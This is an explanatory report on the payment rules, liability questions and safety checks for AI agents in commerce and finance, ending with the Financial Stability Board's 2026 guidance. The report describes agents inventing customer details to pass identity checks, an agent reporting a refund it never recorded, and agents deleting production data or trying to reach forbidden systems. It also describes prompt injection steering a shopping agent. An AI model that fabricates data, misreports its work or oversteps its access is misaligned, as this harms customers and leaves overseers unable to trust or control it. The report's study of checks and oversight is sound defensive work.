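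Pinsent Masons argues in a separate analysis that the current rules suit payments started by people and that agents need new rules on consent. The British government is considering such rules. HM Treasury opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) in July. According to Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026), the Treasury is asking whether existing concepts of authentication, consent and liability still work for agents.

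The UK government has decided to remove the strong customer authentication requirements from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* gives the end of 2028 as the apparent target for the whole new regime and suggests that this date may slip. The EU, by contrast, will put its rules on firms' conduct directly into a new regulation, according to BCLP's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026). A company that offers shopping agents in both the UK and the EU may therefore have to collect consent in two ways.

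### Threats that mandates don't cover

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, organise the research on how agents that trade and pay can be attacked. "SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of paper that sorts existing findings. Their April 2026 paper draws on 142 academic papers, protocol documents, industry reports and accounts of incidents, and divides the threats into five classes. The examples here are illustrations:

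- **Agent integrity:** injected text makes a shopping agent prefer one seller.
- **Transaction authorisation:** an agent pays more than its user allowed.
- **Trust between agents:** a seller's agent pretends to represent a well-known shop.
- **Market manipulation:** a group of agents trades together to move a price.
- **Regulatory compliance:** an agent pays somebody whom sanctions law forbids it to pay.

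AP2's mandates mainly address transaction authorisation. They also limit the harm from a loss of agent integrity, but they can't restore it.

Mao and colleagues are most interested in attacks that begin in one part of a system and do harm in another. They list the parts, including the model's reasoning, its tools, custody of money, and settlement, then check whether a fault in the first part of each pair could get past the defences of the second. They find 12 such routes. If injected text causes the agent to choose the $95 shop, the attack runs from the model's reasoning to the payment.

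Mao and colleagues call several of the 12 routes more speculative because few papers demonstrate them directly. Two people independently labelled a sample of the evidence and agreed closely, but only 17 of the 30 items had labels from both. Their agreement was also about how to classify the attacks, not whether the attacks work.

The paper's description of AP2 is also partly out of date. It presents AP2 as a research proposal in which agents negotiate over "payment intents", whereas version 0.2 is built on mandates. The paper's general argument doesn't depend on this detail, but some of its criticisms of AP2 may not apply to the current version.

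### Card payments and blockchain transfers

If an agent makes a bad purchase, the chance of recovering the money depends partly on how the agent paid. With a card, the buyer can dispute the charge, and their bank may then take the money back from the merchant's bank in a chargeback. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence. AP2's initial version concentrates on cards, and either side could use a signed checkout mandate as evidence.

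A transfer on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, normally has no such procedure. The computers accept a transfer if it is signed with the right secret key. Once they have confirmed it, no bank can reverse it, and the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, are a partial exception because some issuers can freeze them. But the issuer has to cooperate, and a thief may already have exchanged the tokens.

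The secret key therefore matters more than a card number. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source system in which a language model can control such a key directly or have permission to sign with it. Anyone who misleads the model can get it to sign a valid transfer. The owner can lose no more than the wallet's balance, unless the agent can also top it up.

AP2's developers offer a sample that uses x402, a protocol for paying websites automatically. An agent requests a page or some data, and the server replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats its request. If the server's reply is then lost, the agent might pay again. This is more serious than with a card, because the agent can't dispute the duplicate payment.

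Escrow can restore some protection. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the company Virtuals, the buyer and seller first agree on terms, and the system holds the payment until an evaluator decides whether the seller has delivered. The evaluator can itself be an agent, so an attacker who takes it over could release the payment even if the seller has delivered nothing. People who proposed a related standard in March 2026 said that agents on Virtuals' platform had exchanged over $3 million without escrow. Mao and colleagues note that the figure is unaudited.

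### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Under existing law, liability for a payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. In Britain and the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, and a record that somebody used the customer's login does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed. American rules on electronic transfers also protect consumers, but if a consumer has given another person access to their account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Those rules were written for relatives and employees, and how they apply to software is uncertain.

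Buying the shoes for $95 instead of $80 would probably count as authorised, because the purchase met every condition the user signed. British and EU consumers can still return most goods bought online within 14 days for any reason, so a user there could send the shoes back and buy the cheaper pair, but the right to cancel generally excludes concert tickets.

The law firm Ashurst says it is unclear who is liable when an agent goes beyond its mandate or misreads its instructions, and advises companies to address this in their contracts. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects disputes to turn on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

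AP2 is designed to provide evidence that payment networks can use to decide who should pay in a dispute, but it has no rules for making that decision. An adjudicator can combine the mandates and receipts to see what the user signed, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. The specification does not define how long companies must keep these records or how an adjudicator obtains them.

In September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles on transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint that the present allocation of liability is "unclear and inefficient" and that disputes leave out some of the companies involved. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks,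 banks warn* reports that the banks also worry about agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

The banks want liability assigned according to where the risk or error entered, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* ("Six banks propose five principles for safe purchases through agentic AI", 2026). The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the group plans another paper on how to apply them.

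Banks have an interest in this rule because they often have to refund customers first and want to recover the money from whoever made the mistake. The rule still gives sensible results in some of the shoe cases. The credential provider is at fault if it approved $105, and the shop is at fault if it sent shoes that weren't on the list. Merchants seem unsure what to expect. In a survey for The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, 58 per cent of British merchants reported agent purchases on their platforms, but only 41 per cent had high confidence in the liability arrangements.

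The rule is hardest to apply when the agent misunderstood the user and the user approved the wrong shoes. The agent's company could say the user should have read the screen, and the user could say they asked for something else. The mandates wouldn't settle this, because their standard fields record the conditions but not the conversation that led to them. The banks want auditable records that include the customer's instructions, so somebody has to keep what the user typed on Monday, and the company that runs the agent is most likely to have it.

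## Experiments on what checks catch and what they cost

A shop or wallet that checks a mandate correctly will always refuse a $105 payment when the limit is $99.99, but many mistakes don't exceed a clear limit like this. An agent may overwrite the wrong lines of a file, refund a non-refundable ticket, or buy shares because it added up a balance sheet incorrectly. Three studies from 2026 measured how well checks catch such mistakes and how much correct work they block or slow down.

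### Invalid shell commands

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tests deterministic checks on two things that programming agents do all day: running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) and editing files. Each action has one of three outcomes:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect.
- **Clean failure:** a check refuses the action, or it has no effect, and the agent learns this and can try again.
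- **Silent failure:** the action takes effect on the wrong target and raises no error.

Counting silent failures requires knowing the correct results, so Althoubi specified the correct result of every test before running it.

The command test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs on a Linux computer. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi altered such examples to make four equal groups of invalid commands: those with a nonexistent program, a shell syntax error, a nonexistent long option, and a nonexistent short option.

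The check uses the shell to parse the command without running it, looks for the program on the computer, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. This usually takes under three milliseconds.

| Version of the check | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three tests, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |
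| Grammar and program name only | 50.0% | 0.0% |

All 198 false refusals involved a real option that the check failed to find in the help text. The ambiguous options are those with one dash and several letters. In the search program `find`, `-name` is a single option, but in `grep`, `-rn` combines `-r` and `-n`. In this study, abstaining means letting the command through.

Abstaining didn't lower the detection rate, but only because Althoubi had planted no errors of that form. If an agent had typed `-nmae` instead of `-name`, the check would have missed it.

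The 50 per cent in the last row also reflects the experiment's design, because half the invalid commands had bad grammar or called a missing program. Althoubi identified those commands with the same two tools that the check uses, so it was bound to catch them all. In real use, the check can also refuse valid commands, for instance when a user has defined a shortcut that it doesn't recognise.

Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail the grammar or program test and only warning about doubtful options. Most of those warnings would probably be false, because agents seem to issue far fewer invalid commands than the test contained. Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, but all 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If one in 100 of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the check would flag nearly all ten invalid ones and about 69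 valid ones.

The shell would have rejected many of the invalid commands anyway, with a message such as "command not found", so catching them early mostly saves the agent a step. A check like this would have allowed the request that deleted PocketOS's volume and the Prisma command that wiped 22 tables, because both were well formed.

### Line numbers and quoted text

Silent failures were much more common in the editing test, which used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but a colleague adds a line at the top before the edit takes effect. The passage is now at lines 41 to 53, and the editing program still replaces lines 40 to 52 and reports success. This deletes the line before the passage and leaves the passage's last line in place.

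When a file's contents had shifted by one line, edits by line number never succeeded and silently corrupted 99.1 per cent of files. Even in unchanged files, 12.7 per cent of edits that named a whole function replaced a different function with the same name.

The agent can instead quote the text it wants to replace, and the editing program then searches for that text wherever it now is. If the text itself has changed, the search finds nothing and the edit fails cleanly. Althoubi compared several ways of matching after shifting lines or changing the indentation:

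| How the edit finds its place | Correct edits | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Closest match to a quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Almost all the remaining edits failed cleanly. Accepting the closest match allowed many edits to succeed that would otherwise have failed, but it put some in the wrong place. When an edit changed several places in a file, its quotations were shorter, and the closest-match method failed silently in 39.3 per cent of cases.

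Quoting works only if the program rejects a quotation that matches more than one place. When Althoubi had the program use the first match instead, 2.0 per cent of exact quotations produced silent failures. Althoubi's method accepts an inexact match only if it is at least 90 per cent similar and clearly better than the next best. This method had one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51 per cent of the single edits to disturbed files, compared with 98 per cent when the program always took the closest match.

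The same problem affects payments and databases when an action identifies its target by position. If an agent asks to pay the third payee on a list and someone has just added a payee at the top, the money goes to the wrong person. If the request also includes the payee's name and account number, the bank can compare them with the payee in that position. Repeating the condition inside a database write provides a similar check. Althoubi proposes such checks for database writes but didn't test any.

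The study assumes that nobody is attacking the agent and that the agent isn't trying to get around the check. It also doesn't evaluate whether the intended action is wise, so an edit that puts faulty code in the right place counts as a success. Because Althoubi planted the errors, the detection rates may not apply to mistakes that agents make on their own.

### A model that checks each action

A correctly formed refund request can still break an airline's rules. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to apply such rules. The experiments ran on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and changes a database on their behalf. The agent must, for example, verify a customer's identity before changing an order. The benchmark's tools don't enforce every rule, so a forbidden change can go through.

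In the checked version, one language model plays three roles:

1. The planner describes the next step in words, such as "ask for the customer's email address".
2. The actor turns the plan into a message or a tool call.
3. The verifier approves the proposal or rejects it with a reason, and after a rejection the actor tries again.

After three rejections in one turn, the system runs the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations, and counting them as failures would have changed one result.

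In one conversation, a customer wanted a full refund on a basic economy ticket and claimed to have booked it ten hours earlier. The airline's record showed that more than 24 hours had passed and that the customer had no travel insurance. The actor proposed the refund, and the verifier rejected it. The agent then explained the rule and transferred the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome.

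Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 conversations with two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The table compares a plain agent with a planner, actor and verifier when the verifier has the written rules:

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, plain agent | Tasks completed, with verifier | Completed within the rules, plain agent | Completed within the rules, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
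| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Only GLM-4-9B in the airline setting completed fewer tasks, about five fewer out of 150, and that could be chance. The measurable overhead was extra computing, which Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax". The three-role system processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per conversation, partly because of the planner.

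### Why so few tasks were completed safely

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier stopped up to 94.1 per cent of rule-breaking proposals. The rate was highest for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, yet nearly every task that this model completed there involved a violation. They attribute this to agents seldom finding a permitted way to finish after a rejection. Their evidence for this is thin, because the near-zero recovery rate for this model in the shop is based on three rejections on safety grounds.

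Across all runs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3 per cent of tasks when they met neither rejections nor tool errors, 18.7 per cent when they met only rejections, and 7.7 per cent when they met both. Harder tasks probably cause more rejections and tool errors, so these differences don't show how much harm the rejections did.

The verifier's instructions suggest a simpler explanation. It was instructed to approve any tool that looks up a customer's identity, since the agent needs to know who the customer is. But the most common violation was making up the details for these lookups. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

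Violations involving invented data occurred in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. The low rates of safe completion are therefore due at least as much to a gap in the verifier's instructions as to a general weakness of model-based checks. Sah and colleagues propose fixing this with a deterministic rule that refuses any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier step. Similar rules about where a payee came from protect against planted instructions.

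### The effect of longer tasks

GPT-OSS-20B had up to 15 turns per conversation and GLM-4-9B up to 30. Extra turns helped GLM-4-9B. With the verifier, it had completed 14.0 per cent of airline tasks by turn 10 and 25.3 per cent by turn 30. GPT-OSS-20B completed most of its successful tasks within ten turns. In a separate test in the shop, GPT-OSS-20B had up to 80 turns but did not improve after 30. Almost none of its successes complied with the rules, however many turns it had.

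It isn't clear whether the verifier slows an agent enough to matter when turns are limited. For GLM-4-9B as a plain agent in the airline setting, the paper lists the completion rate at 15 turns as 17.3 per cent in one table and 22.0 per cent in another. With the verifier, the rate was 20.7 per cent, so the verifier either raised the rate or slightly lowered it, depending on which table is right.

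Dantas and colleagues give the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty grade because it comes from one study that nobody has replicated. Larger models may also recover better from a rejection.

### Fixed rules on similar tasks

Two other studies found that deterministic checks could raise task completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of the same benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78 per cent of observed failures were silent, meaning that the database was wrong at the end but no tool had returned an error. The agent's own account cannot be relied on to reveal such errors either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an agent that told a customer about a $686 refund that was not recorded in the database.

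Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks that read the database before a change goes through. The cancellation check looks at the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the customer has flown part of the trip. GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0 per cent of tasks with the checks and 29.6 per cent without them, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's completion rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a smaller test that they did not repeat.

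A check that refuses an action can help an agent complete its task. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail. If a check blocks the cancellation and gives the reason, the agent can still do the right thing. The agent may also get stuck. On one task, GPT-4o-mini kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The rules varied greatly in quality. All 161 refusals by the cancellation check were correct, but only two of the 42 refusals by a check on baggage changes were. The overall improvement does not show how often the baggage check was wrong. Reddy and colleagues tested their rules on the same tasks they had used to choose them, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

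Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, turned more of the airline's rules into code. Without the checks, GPT-5 broke at least one of these rules in 20 per cent of runs, and another 10 per cent could not be classified. The checks made such violations impossible by design. GPT-5 completed 70 per cent of tasks with the checks and 68 per cent without, a difference of one task out of 50. With GPT-4o, the checks raised completion from 36 to 48 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance.

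Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74 per cent of the rules they examined across three benchmarks. The others, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, need judgement. A precise and correct rule can improve both safety and task completion, at least if the agent can use the reason for a refusal.

### Five kinds of error in financial answers

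An agent can follow every rule and still act on a wrong number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies services that ignore a misnamed search filter and return a count of the wrong records without reporting an error. Unprotected agents gave wrong answers in 74.0 per cent of tests. Adding a language model that could block suspect results reduced this only to 70.8 per cent. When the harness withheld the suspect number from the agent, the share fell to 1.7 per cent, but mainly because agents gave no answer.

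Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, apply the same caution to financial analysis. They began with 190 wrong answers from a public collection of financial agents' work and had a language model sort them by the earliest cause of the error:

| Category | What goes wrong | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | The agent uses a figure from the wrong period, or one not yet published at the time in question | 3 |
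| Source fidelity | The source doesn't contain the figure, or the agent takes the wrong one | 145 |
| Comparability | The agent compares figures with different units, companies or bases | 8 |
| Accounting integrity | The arithmetic, sign or accounting relationship is wrong | 2 |
| Financial-model fidelity | The agent uses the wrong definition or formula, or misinterprets the result | 32 |

In one case, an agent read the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9 per cent, when it had risen by 65.6 per cent. In another, an agent correctly added −27 and 21 to get −6 but then reported an increase of $6 million. Only two of the wrong answers were mainly due to accounting errors, so a check that just repeated the arithmetic would have missed nearly all the mistakes.

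FinVerify uses a language model to pick out the figures in an answer, with their sources, units and periods. Ordinary code then discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the source, determines which of the five categories apply, and tests each one. It accepts the answer only if every applicable test passes, and rejects it if a test proves an error. If evidence is missing, it abstains, meaning it withholds approval and leaves the answer to a human reviewer.

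For example, a model gave Texas Instruments' total current assets (cash and other assets that a company expects to use or sell within a year) as $8,946 million. It correctly added four figures from the company's filing but left out $4,804 million of inventory, which the filing's definition of the total included. FinVerify recalculated the total as $13,750 million and rejected the answer.

### How reliable the accepted answers were

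The hardest test used 357 multi-step answers from five models, 190 of them wrong. Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language model that simply judged each answer:

| Result | Language model as judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 155 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 21 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 69 | 135 |
| Correct answers rejected | 12 | 65 |
| Abstained | 1 | 67 |

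Accepted-claim precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 56.4 per cent with the judge to 76.7 per cent with FinVerify. But FinVerify accepted only 41 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 93 per cent for the judge. It reached a decision on 81.2 per cent of the answers and abstained on the other 67. Of those, 33 were correct and 34 were wrong, so abstentions gave a reviewer very little indication of whether an answer was correct.

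FinVerify did much better when it could compare an answer with figures that companies filed in a standard electronic format. On 600 such questions, it accepted 484 correct answers and one wrong one. When it had only a passage and a table, its advantage nearly disappeared. On one set of these questions, it rejected four of the 59 wrong answers, and its precision was slightly lower than the judge's.

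The rise to 76.7 per cent probably overstates FinVerify's advantage. Guan and colleagues derived the five categories from the same 190 wrong answers they used in the test, and no person confirmed the language model's sorting. FinVerify also had access to tables from company filings that the judge lacked, and the judge might have done better with them.

FinVerify checks claims, and Guan and colleagues leave it to a separate system to decide whether an agent may act on them. If FinVerify accepts a figure for a company's revenue, for example, an agent still needs authority to buy the shares.

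### What each kind of check can establish

A check on form can establish that a system will be able to read and carry out an action. A check against rules can establish that the action is permitted, provided the rules are right. A check on figures can establish that the numbers behind the action agree with a trusted source. The losses at PocketOS and Citigroup show how an action can meet one of these standards and fail another:

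| Action | Well formed? | Permitted? | Based on correct facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's agent deletes a volume | Yes | Yes, because the token allowed it | No, the agent took the volume for a staging one |
| Citibank sends out Revlon's principal | Yes | Yes, because three people approved it | No, they believed the principal would stay in the bank |
| Citigroup's trader enters a $444 billion basket | Yes | Partly, because hard limits blocked $248 billion | No, the trader meant to sell $58 million |

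Checking the facts might have stopped all three, but only if there was a reliable source to check them against, such as a record of which environments used PocketOS's volume.

The same correct figures can support different decisions about whether to act, as they did for the AllPath operator and his agent.

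## The Financial Stability Board's guidance of October 2026

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, published advice on which checks banks that use agents should rely on and when a person must step in. The FSB recommends 12 practices to banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), four concern the governance of the whole firm and eight concern individual uses of AI, from the first risk assessment to managing suppliers.

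The practices are voluntary, and the FSB cannot make binding rules. The FSB's consultation draft of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a menu from which each firm chooses according to its size, its complexity and the risk of its activities. A large bank whose agent releases payments would need more of the practices than a small insurer whose agent sorts letters.

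### Risks and controls for agents

The June draft warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. Even if each step independently has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a 200-step task has an 18 per cent chance of at least one error. The draft adds that staff can't watch every decision in real time once a firm runs many agents, and that some actions are difficult or impossible to put right.

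According to DIGIT, a life insurer told the FSB it had found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

For agents, the draft suggests that firms:

- define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval
- apply least privilege to each agent and to any sub-agents it starts
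- limit its contact with outside systems until they are confident that it can use them safely
- have staff try to make it break its limits, both before and after deployment
- record the tools and data it uses, and look for access that its task doesn't need
- keep the ability to stop or restrict it.

The guidance makes further suggestions for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. Firms can require human approval or dual authorisation (a form of maker-checker) for transactions above a certain value. They can also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that it prepares a payment and a person sends it.

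The draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. They couldn't approve each of the millions of payments the bank processes a day, but one approved rule can apply to all of them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The draft says the agent helped, but it doesn't separate the agent's effect from other causes.

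### From a value threshold to risk-based triggers

The final text puts more weight on human oversight of agents than the draft did. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB attributes this to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the risks and controls particular to agents. The FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

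InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) ("The FSB proposes risk-based human approval for AI agents") adds that the amount of oversight should depend on the importance and risk of the use, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. The June draft contained the same principle. It is unclear from news reports on the final text whether it still gives a transaction value as an example. The two versions are still compatible if it doesn't, because a value threshold is one kind of risk-based trigger.

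It is a crude one if a firm uses nothing else. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above $10,000. A second company instead requires approval for a payment to a new account, for a daily total to one payee of more than twice the usual amount, and for any deletion of production data:

| What the agent proposes | Threshold of $10,000 | Risk-based triggers |
|---|---|---|
| The usual monthly rent of $12,000 to the landlord | Approval needed | Runs |
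| $9,000 to an account from an email that arrived today | Runs | Approval needed |
| Eleven payments of $950 in one day to a supplier who normally gets one | Runs | Approval needed from the third payment |
| Deletion of a table of customers | Runs, because it has no payment value | Approval needed |

The second company's triggers catch more of the dangerous actions, and the rent payment doesn't set them off. But they need more information, including a reliable record of past payees and amounts. They also need to be in ordinary code outside the agent, because injected text could cause the agent to treat a payment as routine.

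The draft also mentions a low confidence score on the AI's output as a possible trigger. This would help when the system has some sign of an error, but not when an agent is confident and wrong, as PocketOS's agent may well have been.

The draft also lists "human involvement ensures effective oversight" as a misconception. It recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve everything without changes. A firm would learn more from such an investigation if it planted some bad requests, as Anthropic did.

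### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The June draft suggested that firms with many agents should adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text drops this suggestion. According to CNA, it says that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they are given in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

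The comparison with employees was partly useful. A bank gives each employee a login, a manager and a list of permissions, and cancels the login when the employee leaves. It should do the same for each agent. The draft separately recommends individual identifiers for agents, so firms don't need the comparison to justify them.

Managers can misjudge an agent if they expect it to behave as an employee would. An accounts clerk who has handled 500 invoices well will probably handle the next one well, and will probably ask somebody before doing something drastic. An agent with the same record can behave differently the next morning because its supplier has changed the model, and it may respond to a login problem by deleting a disk. A bank that gives agents more authority after a good year, as it does with employees, would be relying on a consistency that may not exist.

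An agent also has no salary or career to lose, so the threat of discipline can't restrain it. The people who deploy it can still lose both, and the draft says that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

### Stopping an agent

The draft lists a "kill switch" as one form of human oversight. The switch can shut the system down completely or hand its work back to people in stages. At an intermediate stage, a payment agent might still be able to read invoices and draft payments but not send them.

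A switch is of limited use if nobody has tested it or if staff have no procedure for using it, as at Knight. If an agent sends two payments a second and staff need 90 seconds to find the right person and button, another 180 payments go out, and on an instant network they are final.

A test of stopping an agent should measure the time from the order to stop until the last action takes effect, including actions by sub-agents and payments waiting in a queue. The firm should cancel the agent's credential at the bank or database as well as sending the stop order to the harness, because a second copy of the agent might still be running. Staff also need a list of half-finished work, so that nobody pays an invoice twice.

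Shutting down an agent can also do harm. If the agent manages a trading position, the shutdown might leave that position unprotected, much as AllPath's stop-losses were off while its strategies were marked as drafts. Firms need to decide in advance who takes over when an agent is shut down.

### Control of suppliers

Most banks don't train the language model behind their agents. The June draft warns that a supplier may change the underlying model without adequate notice, so a bank can end up running a system it has never tested. The draft suggests that before buying a product, a firm should consider how well its staff can oversee the product and how much oversight the supplier provides when it releases an update. The final practice on suppliers also covers their performance, data quality, transparency and plans for keeping the business going if they fail.

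The questions have to cover more than the model. In the PocketOS case, for example, a review of the model alone wouldn't have revealed that Railway's token could delete a volume.

Dependence on the same few suppliers can also create a risk that no single firm sees. If ten brokers' agents use the same model and it misreads a news report, all ten may sell the same share within a minute. Each sale could be within its broker's limits. The draft warns that common models and data can lead to such herding, which could worsen a fall in the market.

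### How firms and campaigners responded

The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the organisations that commented on the draft by the July deadline. They include the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab. At least one person responded independently.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks and welcomed the point that not adopting AI can also be risky. It wanted the FSB to keep its approach principles-based, proportionate to risk and technology-neutral, and it argued against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements.

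There is a good argument for this. The fraud team's approval of every new rule works because there are few rules and each matters a lot. If a regulator required approval of every output, the same agent would be useless for answering routine questions. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly, as the FSB found when it withdrew its own advice on synthetic employees after four months.

However, a firm can satisfy a principle on paper with a control as ineffective as Knight's $2 million limit. A rule that "the system must reject the order" is easier to check than a requirement for "appropriate" oversight. The final text's risk-based triggers seem a reasonable compromise, since each firm chooses its own but a supervisor can ask to see them and test whether they work.

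Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation in the United States, also broadly agreed with the draft's list of risks. Its *Response to Consultation* called the list comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That qualification matters because the ten brokers above could each follow all 12 practices and still sell at the same time.

### How many firms use agents

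Agents are already common in finance if pilots are counted. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported "active agentic adoption". More than half of these adopters (29 per cent of respondents) were running pilots, and the rest (23 per cent) were scaling up agents or using them to transform their business. These figures don't show how many had let an agent move money.

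Adoption figures are higher in surveys of AI in general. PYMNTS reports from its own research that 95 per cent of large financial firms have widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. That group could include a firm whose programmers use a coding assistant but which has no agents with access to a payment system.

According to the FSB's draft, banks use AI widely in fraud detection and document processing but are more cautious about using it for core decisions such as whom to lend to. The FSB also found little evidence of generative AI trading with full autonomy. Much of its advice on payments and trades therefore comes before agents are widely used for them, while firms can still design in the controls from the start.

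### Rules that already bind

Adopting the FSB's practices doesn't excuse a firm from its legal duties. Most of those duties don't specifically mention agents, but they attach to the firm or to the action, so they generally apply whether a person or an agent acts.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. If a bank's agent adds a column to a production database, the bank needs the same evidence as if an employee had added it.

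The rules on system changes may not cover an UPDATE that wrongly closes 40,000 accounts, because it alters the data but not the software or its settings. DORA's requirements on access and data integrity would still apply. DORA also requires a firm that restores backup data using its own systems to use systems that are physically and logically separate from the original. A bank whose only recent backup was on the same volume as its database, as PocketOS's was, would struggle to comply.

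Under Britain's senior managers regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed computer migration in 2018, finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised a key supplier properly. A manager who accepted an AI agent supplier's assurances without checking them could face a similar complaint, though the TSB case did not involve an agent.

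In the United States, banks' practice on model risk grew out of guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. An agent fits this definition poorly because its output can be an action, such as sending $98 to an account. A bank that applied the definition narrowly might test the credit-scoring model an agent uses but not the agent itself.

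In addition to the Market Access Rule's limits on orders, American brokers have a broader duty under FINRA's Rule 3110 to supervise their business through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. FINRA said in 2024 that its rules still apply when firms use generative AI, so a broker can't defend an agent's unsuitable recommendation by saying that no employee made it.

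### Validation before deployment

Limits and approvals apply to one action at a time. Banks also check beforehand whether a system is fit for its job, a process they call validation. The 2011 American guidance divided validation into three parts: a review of whether the design is sound, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

The FSB's draft describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing one. In tests, the new model didn't consistently do better. Its training data also didn't represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. A limit on each trade would probably not have revealed the problem, because a mediocre model can produce thousands of trades that each look reasonable.

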